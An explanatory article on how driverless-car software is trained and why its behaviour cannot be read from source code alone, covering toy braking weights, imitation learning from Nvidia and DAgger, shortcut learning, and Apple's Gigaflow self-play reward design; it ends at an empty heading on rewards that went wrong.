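# Self-learning driving algorithms and why a driverless car's behaviour cannot be fully read from its source code

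## Code, weights and training data in a driverless car

Software steers, brakes and accelerates a driverless car. Engineers call this software the driving stack, and it includes everything from processing raw sensor readings to sending commands to the steering motor and brakes. Part of it is ordinary source code, which programmers write and other programmers can read. A large part consists of neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, whose result depends on many stored numbers called weights. A training program, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them slightly over many examples until the network's outputs are close to what its makers want.

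Driverless cars are in everyday service. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company's robotaxis have travelled more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Some of such a car's behaviour can be read from its source code, but much of its driving cannot, because people write some parts of the software and train others.

### One camera frame through the stack

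Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when its camera photographs a stopped van 30 metres ahead. The photograph is a grid of brightness values. Hand-written code fetches the grid from the camera, attaches the time and passes it on.

Perception, the part of the stack that works out what is around the car, is usually a trained network. IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* (2016) recounts how engineers turned to machine learning because traditional software could not handle camera images. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a stack in which one network combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) readings over time. A person can check some of its output, such as a list of objects. The rest consists of "embeddings", long rows of numbers that later networks use and that have no fixed meaning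 for a human reader.

The prediction software then estimates where other road users will be in the next few seconds. A programmer could write a crude rule for this (the van stays put, the cyclist keeps her speed), but current systems mostly use neural networks trained on recorded traffic.

The planner chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Much of this work has moved from hand-written code to trained networks. Openpilot shows the change well because its maker, comma.ai, publishes the source code, though it is a driver-assistance system and a person must watch the road. In earlier versions, a network predicted where a human driver would be a moment later, and a hand-tuned optimisation routine called model predictive control worked out a feasible way to get there. For steering, comma.ai first moved that routine out of the car and into the training process. With *openpilot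 0.10* (2025), the company dropped it from steering altogether, and from speed control in Experimental mode. In Chill mode, the ordinary setting, a conventional policy for following the car in front still governs speed. How far a trained network controls the approach to a stopped van therefore depends on which mode the driver has picked.

Control, the last step, turns the chosen path into motor commands. Its code is usually hand-written and often includes firm limits. Under the rules in comma.ai's *Safety* documentation, the driver can always take over by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the software caps the steering so that even at full actuation the car needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. The company also holds its safety-relevant code to strict guidelines such as MISRA C, a rulebook for writing dependable programs in C. A reader can learn this part of the car's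 behaviour from the source code, because the cap applies whatever path the network outputs.

Some driving systems add a runtime guard, a separate check that can block a proposed path while the car drives. Waymo's guard compares every path with physical limits and traffic law, but Waymo describes it as AI-based, so it may not be a readable list of rules.

### The same program with two sets of weights

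A braking network small enough to work out by hand makes the division between code and weights concrete. It has two inputs, the closing speed *v* in metres per second and the distance *d* in metres, and three weights. This is the entire program:

```
score = w1*v + w2*d + w3
if score > 0: brake
```

Now load two different sets of weights and show both cars the van.

| | w1 | w2 | w3 | Score at v = 15, d = 30 | Result |
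|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 2 | −1 | 5 | 30 − 30 + 5 = 5 | brakes |
| Car B | 2 | −1 | −5 | 30 − 30 − 5 = −5 | does not brake |

The two cars run identical source code. A reader can learn from it only that braking depends in some way on speed and distance. With a positive w2, the same code would make a car brake for distant vans and ignore near ones.

The weights come from training data and a loss function. For this network, the training data would be records of human driving, each giving the speed, the distance and whether the driver braked at one moment. The loss function is a formula that gives a single number for how far the network's output is from the recorded answer. For a yes-or-no answer, engineers commonly convert the score *s* into a probability of braking, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and set the loss to −ln *p* when the human driver braked.

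Suppose the recorded driver braked for the van. Car A's score of 5 gives a probability of 0.993 and a loss of 0.007. Car B's score of −5 gives a probability of 0.007 and a loss of about 5. Training shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, with larger shifts for weights that affect the loss more. With a step size of 0.001, one step takes car B's weights from (2, −1, −5) to roughly (2.015, −0.970, −4.999), and the score rises from −5 to about −3.9. After five steps the score is just above zero and car B brakes at 30 metres. People chose the formula, the examples, the loss and the step size, but the training calculation changed the weights without anyone editing the program.

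After those five steps the weights are about (2.07, −0.87, −5.00). They also change how car B brakes at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), although the training data had no examples at that speed. The car now starts braking about 66 metres from an obstacle instead of 55. Anyone can calculate such a change in advance when there are only three weights, but engineers mostly discover it by testing when there are millions.

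Networks that drive real cars work on the same principle, but they typically output a path or a control command instead of a yes or no, and the loss is averaged over a very large number of examples.

### Ways to build, train and test a stack

The stack that handled the van frame above was modular, meaning that it had separate parts, each with a defined output that engineers can inspect. In end-to-end driving, engineers train the whole stack together, from sensor data to a planned path or to the controls, so an error in the final path can change weights as far back as the first layer that handled the image. The term "end-to-end" is now used loosely. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many systems described this way still produce object lists, maps or occupancy grids along the way. It counts a stack as end-to-end if its makers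 optimise these intermediate outputs for the final driving result. It also notes that when a unified network fails, finding the part responsible can be harder than in a modular stack.

Waymo claims a middle position. It can train its network end to end, but keeps explicit objects and road elements so that other software can check them. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, said competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo competes with those companies, so its criticism is not neutral, but it matches what Guan and colleagues found in the research literature about the difficulty of tracing a fault.

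One training method, imitation learning, adjusts the network until its output matches what human drivers did in recorded situations. The braking example used this kind of loss. In reinforcement learning, the network drives, normally in simulation, and its actions are rewarded or penalised by a scoring formula rather than compared with recorded answers. Training then makes the better-scoring actions more likely. Imitation learning is more common in published end-to-end work, but many developers combine the two.

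Driving software can be tested in open or closed loop. An open-loop test runs the software on recorded data and compares the path the network proposes with the one the human took. The proposed path does not affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, the car's choices change what happens next, and other road users may react. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared learned planners before and after further training on new recordings. For a planner called PlanTF, the open-loop error (the average distance from the human's path) fell in 6 of 12 training runs. In closed loop, the retrained planner scored worse than the original in all 12, so a developer relying only on the open-loop error would have released a worse planner in half the runs.

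### What "self-learning" means

Self-learning cars in service are generally retrained centrally. The cars send in recordings, engineers retrain the networks in a data centre, and every car gets the new version by wireless update. Between updates the weights in the car stay fixed, so a near miss on Tuesday does not make it more careful on Wednesday. Waymo, for example, deploys a retrained driving system only after simulation tests and a safety review. comma.ai trained the driving network in *openpilot 0.11* (2026) inside a simulator, itself a neural network that the company had trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. *AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tighter version of the same loop, in which a large, accurate network in the cloud guides the retraining, also done off the vehicle, of a small one for the car.

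One exception is torqued, a program in openpilot since comma.ai's *openpilot 0.9.0* (2022). It estimates, live and separately for each car, how strongly the car responds to a given steering force and how much friction the steering has. Tyre wear and air pressure alter both. The program fits a line to recent measurements and saves the result at the end of the trip for use on the next. A later version also estimates the delay in the steering. This is learning on board the car, but it covers only a few physical quantities with names and units and does not change the weights of the driving network.

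Changing the network itself while the car is driving is still a research subject. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for coping with sudden fog or sensor noise. At each step the software compares the car's actual position with the one the network had predicted, and measures how uncertain the perception outputs are. It then adjusts about 0.11 per cent of the weights, which takes about 20 milliseconds, and keeps the adjustment only if the new weights would have predicted the car's last movement better. On average this removed 30 per cent of the rise in collision rate that the disturbances had caused. The researchers tested the method on recorded drives and in simulation with traffic that does not react, and they reset the weights after each scene or sample. They warn that small errors in successive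 updates can add up until the network drifts away from anything its makers tested.

Type approval gives regulators another reason to dislike on-board learning. Many countries require this permission before a vehicle model or system can be sold, and it rests on the assumption that all cars of a type are alike. Records at GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, show that the United Nations working party on automated vehicles listed learning in an individual car, as opposed to a whole fleet, among its unresolved issues before a May 2021 session. In the discussion under GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the car manufacturers' international association backed the working party's view that a new version of approval-relevant AI software needs its own approval. On that view, a car that changed its own approved network would need to be approved again.

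### Four reasons why the source code is not enough

The claim that nobody can fully read a driverless car's behaviour from its source code combines four facts, which are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies.

A driving system can follow a rule that isn't written in its source code. When comma.ai announced version 0.9.0 of openpilot, it wrote that its models "are never explicitly told about traffic-lights or stop signs" but had learned to obey them. It also warned users to expect frequent mistakes from this feature. The planning code contains no rule about red lights. The code specifies how to run and train a network, and the network learned to stop from recordings of people who stopped.

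**The weights determine the car's behaviour, but people cannot read them, even with the code alongside.** Car A's three weights amount to the rule "at 15 metres per second, brake within 35 metres". But PlanTF, a small planner by current standards, has 2,023,073 weights, and no single weight represents vans or caution. Phillip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told IEEE Spectrum in 2016 that anyone who looks inside such a model finds only statistical numbers. He gave the example of a car trained to avoid pedestrians using staff in orange safety shirts. The network may have learned to recognise people or orange shirts, and inspecting the numbers does not show which. MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* (2016) quoted Karl Iagnemma, founder of the robotaxi company nuTonomy, who called the result of end-to-end training "a fairly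 inscrutable function". The article added that tracing an error to a feature of the image may be hard, though not impossible.

Readable outputs can even mislead. Openpilot 0.11 outputs lane lines and road edges only to display them on its screen. The end-to-end driving policy does not use them, so a passenger who sees the lines in the right place learns little about why the car steers as it does.

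**The behaviour depends on situations that nobody has listed.** Even if engineers could read a network perfectly, they would learn only how it handles the situations they thought to check. Engineers traditionally write down requirements and test the code against them, but Koopman complained that with machine learning "you don't know how to write the requirements". He imagined a car trained in summer, when nobody wore a hat, that later encounters someone wearing one. A complete list of situations is impossible because there are too many possible inputs. The camera images in comma.ai's simulator measure only 128 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 98,304 values each. If every value can take 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 236,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are meaningless speckle, but those that could occur on a street are still far too many to go through. Hand-written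 software also faces unforeseen situations, and mathematics limits what anyone can prove about programs in general, but engineers can at least see from a hand-written rule which cases the programmer had in mind.

**The behaviour changes with each retraining.** What testers establish about one version may not hold for the next, even if the car's code has not changed. Li and colleagues tested a planner called PlanTF before and after retraining. The original passed 32 of 56 simulated scenes, where a pass meant driving for 20 seconds without an at-fault collision, on the drivable part of the road, in the right direction and with reasonable progress. After they retrained all its weights on new recordings, one type of scene after another, it failed 19 of those 32 scenes and passed 4 that it had failed before. The test was small, and the researchers had trained the planner themselves rather than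 taking it from a car in service. Gentler retraining methods also did much less damage. When they trained only a small add-on to another planner and mixed stored examples from earlier rounds into the training data, that planner lost 1 of its 48 passes and gained 2. Even then, they could only find out which scene it now failed by running them all again.

Code and weights together make a complete program, which gives the same output for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences between chips. Given the same input, Car B will score the van at −5 every time until somebody changes the weights. Some planners deliberately use random numbers. The second planner that Li and colleagues tested starts from random noise and refines it into a path in ten steps. A computer generates such noise from a starting number, called the seed, and the researchers fixed the seed so that they could repeat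 each result. On a real road, no two camera frames are exactly alike, so a car may pass the same junction safely a hundred times and falter on the next. An investigator can rerun that moment and see exactly what the network put out, but needs the weights and the recorded sensor data as well as the code.

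## Nvidia's 2016 steering network: learning by copying drivers

A neural network was steering a van around Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, gave it 1,217 inputs: a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32, and one feedback value. These led to 29 units in a middle layer and then to 46 outputs, 45 of which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. That comes to roughly 37,000 weights. Real footage in enough variety was hard to collect, so Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 artificial road images. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunshine, at half a metre per second. Training had taken half an hour, whereas colleagues had spent months programming and tuning a conventional vision system to a similar level. (Theirs drove the same course twice as fast, but on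 a quicker computer.)

The network was small enough that people could still make some sense of its weights. When every training road had the same width, Pomerleau found middle units that responded to whole roads in particular positions. After he changed only the training images, to include roads of different widths, a typical middle unit responded to a single road edge instead.

One output indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and the program fed that value back in with the next image. The value rarely changes between images, so the network could have scored well by copying it. Pomerleau prevented this by feeding in random values early in training. He also warned that a network learning from a human driver needs examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as of accurate driving. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks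 for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1990) reported that ALVINN could learn from a person at the wheel in under five minutes and drive at up to 20 miles per hour (32 km/h).

### Seventy-two hours of driving

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip company Nvidia took up the idea with far more data and computing power. Their network takes one camera image and outputs one number, the steering command. The first of its nine layers rescales the image by a fixed formula that training does not change. The next five are convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. In the last three, every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The network has about 250,000 weights.

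The steering command is 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres. It is zero on a straight road, positive for right turns and negative for left turns. The team recorded about 72 hours of human driving, most of it in New Jersey, by day and night and in rain, fog and snow. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, used ten images per second, and included extra images of curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight.

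Engineers call this kind of copying behaviour cloning. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe it as the simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning. For Nvidia's network, training looks for the weights θ that make this number as small as possible:

```
L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ( f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ )²
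```

Here *xᵢ* is an image, *yᵢ* the steering command that belongs to it, *f* the network's output and *N* the number of images.

Suppose the driver was taking a right-hand bend with a radius of 100 metres, so the recorded command is 0.010. The network puts out 0.006, which would take the car wide. The squared error is 0.004², or 0.000016. The training program works out how much a small change in each weight would move the output. If this sensitivity is 0.01 for every weight and the step size is also 0.01 (both figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple), each weight moves by 0.01 × 2 × 0.004 × 0.01 = 0.0000008. Across 250,000 weights, these changes raise the output by 0.002, from 0.006 to 0.008, and the squared error falls by three-quarters. The next images move the same weights again, often in the opposite direction, and nothing in the calculation records why the driver turned.

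### Shifted cameras

Recordings of good drivers contain few examples of a car drifting from the centre of its lane. A network trained only on well-centred images has no examples of how to correct a drift, and the Nvidia team expected a car steered by such a network to slide slowly off the road.

Nvidia's team put three cameras behind the windscreen. The left camera's picture is close to what the centre camera would take if the car were further left, so the team added it to the training data but replaced the driver's steering command with one that would bring the car back to its proper place within two seconds. They warped the images to simulate other shifts and rotations, on the rough assumption that everything below the horizon is flat ground.

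At 15 metres per second, a car covers 30 metres in two seconds. Moving half a metre sideways over that distance requires an arc with a radius of about 900 metres. On a straight road, the command attached to the shifted image is therefore about 0.0011 instead of 0, ignoring the final correction that straightens the car. This command came from the engineers' geometry rather than a driver's steering, so part of the network's behaviour started out as a readable formula, although it reached the car only through the weights.

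### What 98 per cent autonomy meant

The team first tested the network in a simulator built on recordings of about 100 miles of driving. The simulator warped each recorded frame to match the position where the network's steering would have put the car. It counted an intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, and the team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds:

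```
autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 s / elapsed time in s) × 100
```

Ten interventions in ten minutes give an autonomy score of 90 per cent. On real roads, the team measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. This was about 98 per cent on a typical drive from the team's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, and the car covered ten miles of the Garden State Parkway with no intervention.

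At six seconds per takeover, a score of 98 per cent still allows 12 takeovers an hour, or one every five minutes. The measure also counts a drift towards the verge the same as a drift towards an oncoming lorry. NVIDIA reported that a later version of the network, PilotNet, averaged about 500 kilometres of motorway between takeovers. The company suggested using it as one layer in a system with more sensors and maps.

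### Lane markings without labels

Each training image came only with a steering command, and no one had labelled lane markings or road edges. Yet when Bojarski's team displayed the output of the first two convolutional layers for an image of an unpaved road, the outline of the road was clearly visible. For an image of a forest with no road, the same layers produced mostly noise.

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) then mapped the parts of an image that most influenced the steering. In one scene these were the lane lines and the lower edges of cars, and on a street without markings they were the parked cars. To check the maps, the researchers shifted only the highlighted regions sideways in 200 images. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted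 only the background. They had widened each region by 30 pixels, so the test confirms roughly where the important part of the image lies but not exactly which feature matters.

As with openpilot and red lights, nobody had written a rule about lane markings into the source code. The 2016 team also noted that the network has no clear boundary between the part that finds the road and the part that steers.

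### How small errors add up

A network can match the human very closely on recorded images and still drive badly, because each steering error changes the next image. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived an upper limit on the effect of such errors. In their analysis, a drive consists of *T* decisions, each with a penalty of at most 1, and ε is the network's average chance of deciding differently from the expert in situations that the expert's own driving produces. The network's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε.

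If ε = 0.0001 (one wrong decision in 10,000) and *T* = 600 (a minute of driving at ten decisions a second), the limit is 600 × 600 × 0.0001 = 36.

The square comes from multiplying the chance of an error by the number of decisions that can go wrong after it, since both grow with the length of the drive. Over 600 decisions, the chance of an error reaches about 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06. An error may take the car somewhere the expert never went, so the training data contain no examples of what to do there, and in the worst case every later decision is wrong too. If the errors all fall at the very start of the drive, the expected number of wrong decisions is then 0.06 × 600 = 36. If they are spread evenly over the minute, the worst case is about half that.

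If the network errs just as rarely in the situations its own driving leads to, the limit becomes *uT*ε, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* = 1, the limit is *T*ε, or 0.06 instead of 36. If the expert may need 20 bad steps to recover, *u* is 20 and the limit is 1.2. Beside a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears. These limits are worst cases. A car that has drifted a little can often steer back, which Nvidia's shifted images were meant to teach.

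DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed for training on the learner's own mistakes:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a network on the recording.
2. The network drives, and a computer records every situation it gets into.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The engineers add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the network and return to step 2.

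After the last round, Ross and colleagues keep the version that does best on a separate test. They tried the method in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The learner was a simple linear formula that steered five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, about 1,000 images, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. Extra laps by the expert alone did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. Similarly, the expert in Super Mario Bros. always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner trained only on that play often got stuck when it ended up right against one.

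With a real car, step 2 means letting a half-trained network make driving mistakes, and step 3 means asking a person for the right steering angle in thousands of situations that arose while the network was driving. The small limit also depends on finding a network that matches the expert on all the collected data, including recoveries, which may be harder than matching good driving alone.

### Shortcuts

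DAgger was designed for situations missing from the training data, but networks can also go wrong because of information the data contains. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a camera view that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light coincides almost perfectly with braking in the recordings, so a network can score very well on them by learning to brake when the light is on. On the road, however, the light stays off until something else applies the brake.

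The researchers tested the idea in five simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. Comparison networks had the same design and demonstrations but no usable record of the previous action. The networks with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the comparison networks, or never performed as well. In Pong, the extra information reduced the error on held-out recordings but also lowered the score in actual play.

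For driving, de Haan and colleagues pointed to *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang, Devin and colleagues trained networks to drive in the game Grand Theft Auto V. One network received the car's recent path as an extra input and another did not. The network with the history predicted held-out recordings better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and averaged more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Results varied widely between runs, especially for collisions. Wang and colleagues reported that the history hurt driving but did not test why, so causal confusion is a plausible but unproven explanation.

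As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained a network with inputs switched on and off at random, then let it drive with different sets of inputs and kept the set that scored best. A few dozen trial runs were enough in the simplest tasks, but the researchers left realistic driving to later work.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, a 2020 paper, focuses on the case where the misleading clue is the previous action, which usually matches the next one. Suppose a driver brakes once in a minute, and the network decides ten times a second whether to brake. The right answer changes only twice in 600 decisions, when braking starts and when it ends. A network that repeats the previous action would be right 99.7 per cent of the time but would never start to brake.

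A network can make the same kind of mistake with the car's own speed. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained networks in the CARLA driving simulator. In the recordings, a car that is standing still, such as at a red light, is nearly always still standing a moment later, so some of the networks stopped and did not start again. Codevilla and colleagues compared 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of training data, and this failure became more common as the data grew. In most test conditions, the networks trained on only 10 hours drove best.

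They partly remedied this by making the network also estimate the car's speed from the image, so that its visual layers had to pick up cues such as traffic lights and free space. In a town and weather absent from the training data, the share of trips completed in time without a collision rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but only from 54 to 56 per cent in ordinary traffic. Some cars still got stuck.

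The teacher in these experiments was itself a program with written rules, including one to stop completely for a pedestrian less than five metres away. Nobody could read those rules in the weights of a network trained to copy the program. Two networks with the same code and data differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the images, but they made different mistakes. One ran into other vehicles more often, and the other tended to stop when nothing was in its way.

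Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested reliance on speed more directly in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They altered the inputs to VAD, an end-to-end driving network, while testing it on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They also trained a small network without camera images, using only the car's speed, acceleration, turning rate and a command to go left, right or straight.

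| Network and input | Average distance from the human's path | Planned paths that hit something |
|---|---|---|
| VAD, normal input | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| VAD, cameras blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% |
| VAD, speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% |
| Small network without a camera | 0.35 m | 0.37% |

The wrong speed reading is the weaker evidence, since where a car will be in three seconds depends on its current speed, and an error there would disrupt almost any planner. The blank cameras are stronger evidence, because VAD could no longer detect anything, yet its average error grew by only nine centimetres. This is partly because 73.9 per cent of nuScenes is straight driving, where carrying on as before is usually right. The cameras did matter for safety, as the rate of planned collisions rose by more than half without them, but a developer watching only the average error would hardly have noticed.

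### Imitation in 2025 and 2026

Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, still lists copying the previous action and relying on the car's own speed and motion among the reasons why learned planners fail. That list rests on earlier studies, but in Look's own comparison on nuScenes, the camera-free network from Li, Yu and colleagues has the smallest average error, 0.35 metres, ahead of the learned planner UniAD and all the hand-written planners that Look tested.

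Robotics researchers are also still working on causal confusion. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a simulated two-armed robot that learned from demonstrations in which six irrelevant cubes were always in the same place. When the researchers changed the scene, a version designed not to rely on such false clues succeeded in 82 to 96 per cent of trials, depending on the change.

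Artificially disturbed training examples, the idea behind Nvidia's shifted cameras, are still a standard remedy, and Look writes that behaviour cloning needs them to drive robustly. Another approach leaves the trained network alone and corrects its commands. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a runtime guard to TransFuser v6, a leading imitation-trained network, because even strong networks of this kind can run a red light or brake too late. The guard has five written rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. If a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that complies. In simulated tests with unusual situations, the guard raised the success rate by 15 per cent and cut safety-critical collisions by up to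 53 per cent. The rules are readable, but they rely on what the network and the radar detect, so the guard can still miss a red light that the network has failed to recognise.

Developers can also train the network in simulation, where its steering affects what happens next, as comma.ai did for openpilot 0.11. Or they can train it to maximise a reward instead of copying human drivers.

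## Gigaflow: learning by trial and error in simulation

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a driving network without showing it any human driving. The network practised in Gigaflow, a simulator the team built, where it controlled every moving car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Researchers call this self-play, and it produced the strongest programs for chess and Go. *TerraZero* (2026) describes it as an automatic curriculum, because the other road users become more skilled as the network improves and nobody has to design harder lessons.

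A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one computer with eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors. Gigaflow runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and simulates 42 years of driving per hour for less than $5 per million kilometres. It saves a great deal of computing by giving each car numbers instead of simulated camera images. These numbers describe things such as the positions and speeds of the car's neighbours, the road edges and the state of the traffic lights.

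### From one decision to new weights

Reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle, which runs like this in Gigaflow:

1. **State.** The car receives its own speed and position, the nearby road, its next waypoint and the 20 nearest road users. It does not receive other drivers' destinations.
2. **Action.** The network assigns a probability to each of 12 actions, and the program draws one. An action changes the car's acceleration, forwards or backwards and to the side.
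3. **Reward.** The simulator moves everything on by 0.3 seconds, and a formula scores the result, for example with 1 point for reaching a waypoint.
4. **Return.** The program adds up the rewards that followed each action and counts later ones slightly less.
5. **Policy update.** Training makes an action more likely if its return was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse.

The policy is the network that chooses the actions. Training looks for the weights θ that make this number as large as possible:

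```
J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + … ]
```

Here *r* is the reward at each step, E is the average over many drives with those weights, and γ is the discount factor, 0.999 in Gigaflow. A reward that comes one minute later is 200 steps later, so it counts 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.82 times as much as an immediate one.

A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return. Suppose it estimates 0.80, the car brakes, and the return comes to 0.93. The difference of 0.13 is called the advantage, and training makes braking more likely in similar situations. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much each round changes the probabilities of actions. Once an action's probability has risen by a fifth, say from 10 to 12 per cent, raising it further does not improve the training objective in that round. On most stretches of road the critic already predicts the outcome well,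 so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discarded the roughly 80 per cent of decisions with an advantage near zero, which made training 2.3 times as fast.

### The reward function

Gigaflow's reward adds up ten terms:

| Term | When it applies | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 |
| Collision | Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | −(0 to 3), and −0.1 for each m/s of speed |
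| Off-road | Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Red light | Crossing the stop line on red | −(0 to 1) |
| Comfort | Harsh acceleration or jerk, per step | −(0 to 0.1) for each limit exceeded |
| Lane direction | Facing along the lane or against it | Small bonus or penalty |
| Lane centre | Distance from a preferred position in the lane | Small bonus or penalty |
| Speed | Moving along the lane at over 2.5 m/s | Up to 0.0025 per second |
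| Reversing | Moving backwards | −(0.00025 to 0.0075) per second |
| Time | Any time spent moving | −0.000025 per second |

Where the table gives a range, the program draws a value for each car at the start of a drive and feeds it to the network. A car with a collision setting near zero has little reason to avoid a crash. The other cars are not given its setting, so they have to learn to cope with reckless drivers.

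Anyone can read this table in a minute, but it is much harder to predict from the table how a car will drive, even at a single junction.

Suppose a car has to turn across a line of traffic to reach its destination just beyond. It can push into a small gap now at 5 metres per second, or wait 20 seconds for a safe one. Count only the goal reward and the collision penalty, and assume that a collision ends the drive. If the collision setting is α and the chance of a collision is *p*, pushing in is worth on average

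```
(1 − p) × 1 − p × (α + 0.5)
```

Waiting earns the same point 67 steps later, when it is worth 0.999⁶⁷ = 0.935. The better choice depends on α and *p*:

| Collision setting | p = 0.5% | p = 2% | p = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 0.990: push in | 0.960: push in | 0.920: wait |
| α = 3 | 0.978: push in | 0.910: wait | 0.820: wait |

The reward function contains α but not *p*, the chance of a collision, which depends on whether the drivers in the line brake for a car that pushes in. Those drivers are learning at the same time as that car, with the same weights. If they learn to brake, *p* falls, and pushing in can become the better choice even for the most cautious car. In practice, finding out what the cars will learn requires running the training.

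### Behaviour that no term asked for

The network's driving changed during training under a fixed reward formula. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested it at several stages on a road where an obstruction forced all lanes into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only cars on the right got through. At ten billion, cars in the left-hand lane sometimes managed to merge, and at 100 billion, every car merged reliably.

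The reward has no term for merging, overtaking or detours, yet the trained network overtook a car that had stopped in front of it and took another route when the road was blocked 156 metres ahead. It briefly used the oncoming lane to get away from a car accelerating behind it. To turn around, it made a three-point turn or drove round the block, depending on the traffic.

Changing the settings changes the driving style without any retraining. Some effects are easy to guess. A lower red-light penalty makes the car more willing to run red lights, and a lower comfort penalty leads to more aggressive turns. Others are less obvious. One setting moves the car's preferred position within its lane by up to half a metre, and cars set to favour the right side of their lane tended to pick the left-hand lane, where they could be further from the edge of the road. The team found such effects by running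 200 random combinations of settings through a range of scenes, grouping the resulting paths and calculating which settings best explained the differences.

### Test scores and the 3 million kilometres

The Apple team tested one network, without further training, in three simulators that other groups had built. It averaged 94.7 out of 100 on three CARLA tests, compared with 88.3 for the best earlier planner. In nuPlan, which starts from recorded traffic, it scored 93.8 against 92.2. In Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings, it scored 99.16 against 94.3 on a scale that the team devised because Waymax has no overall score. The network had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers judged it to be at fault in five of them.

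The researchers report an average of 17.5 years of simulated driving, or over 3 million kilometres, between incidents, meaning a collision or a car leaving the road. They compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for drivers in the United States, but the two figures measure different things. The simulated figure shows how rarely cautious copies of one network crash into each other in good conditions. In the test, the same network drove all 50 cars in each world, with settings chosen for caution. The researchers had also removed random disturbances from the cars' motion, restored regular traffic lights, let the network decide 15 times a second and made vehicles appear 10 centimetres larger on each side.

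Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and left out most of perception. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses the missing perception by training cars in self-play directly from simulated images. It uses a version of DAgger because reinforcement learning would need far more practice to train such a large network.

### Rewards that went wrong

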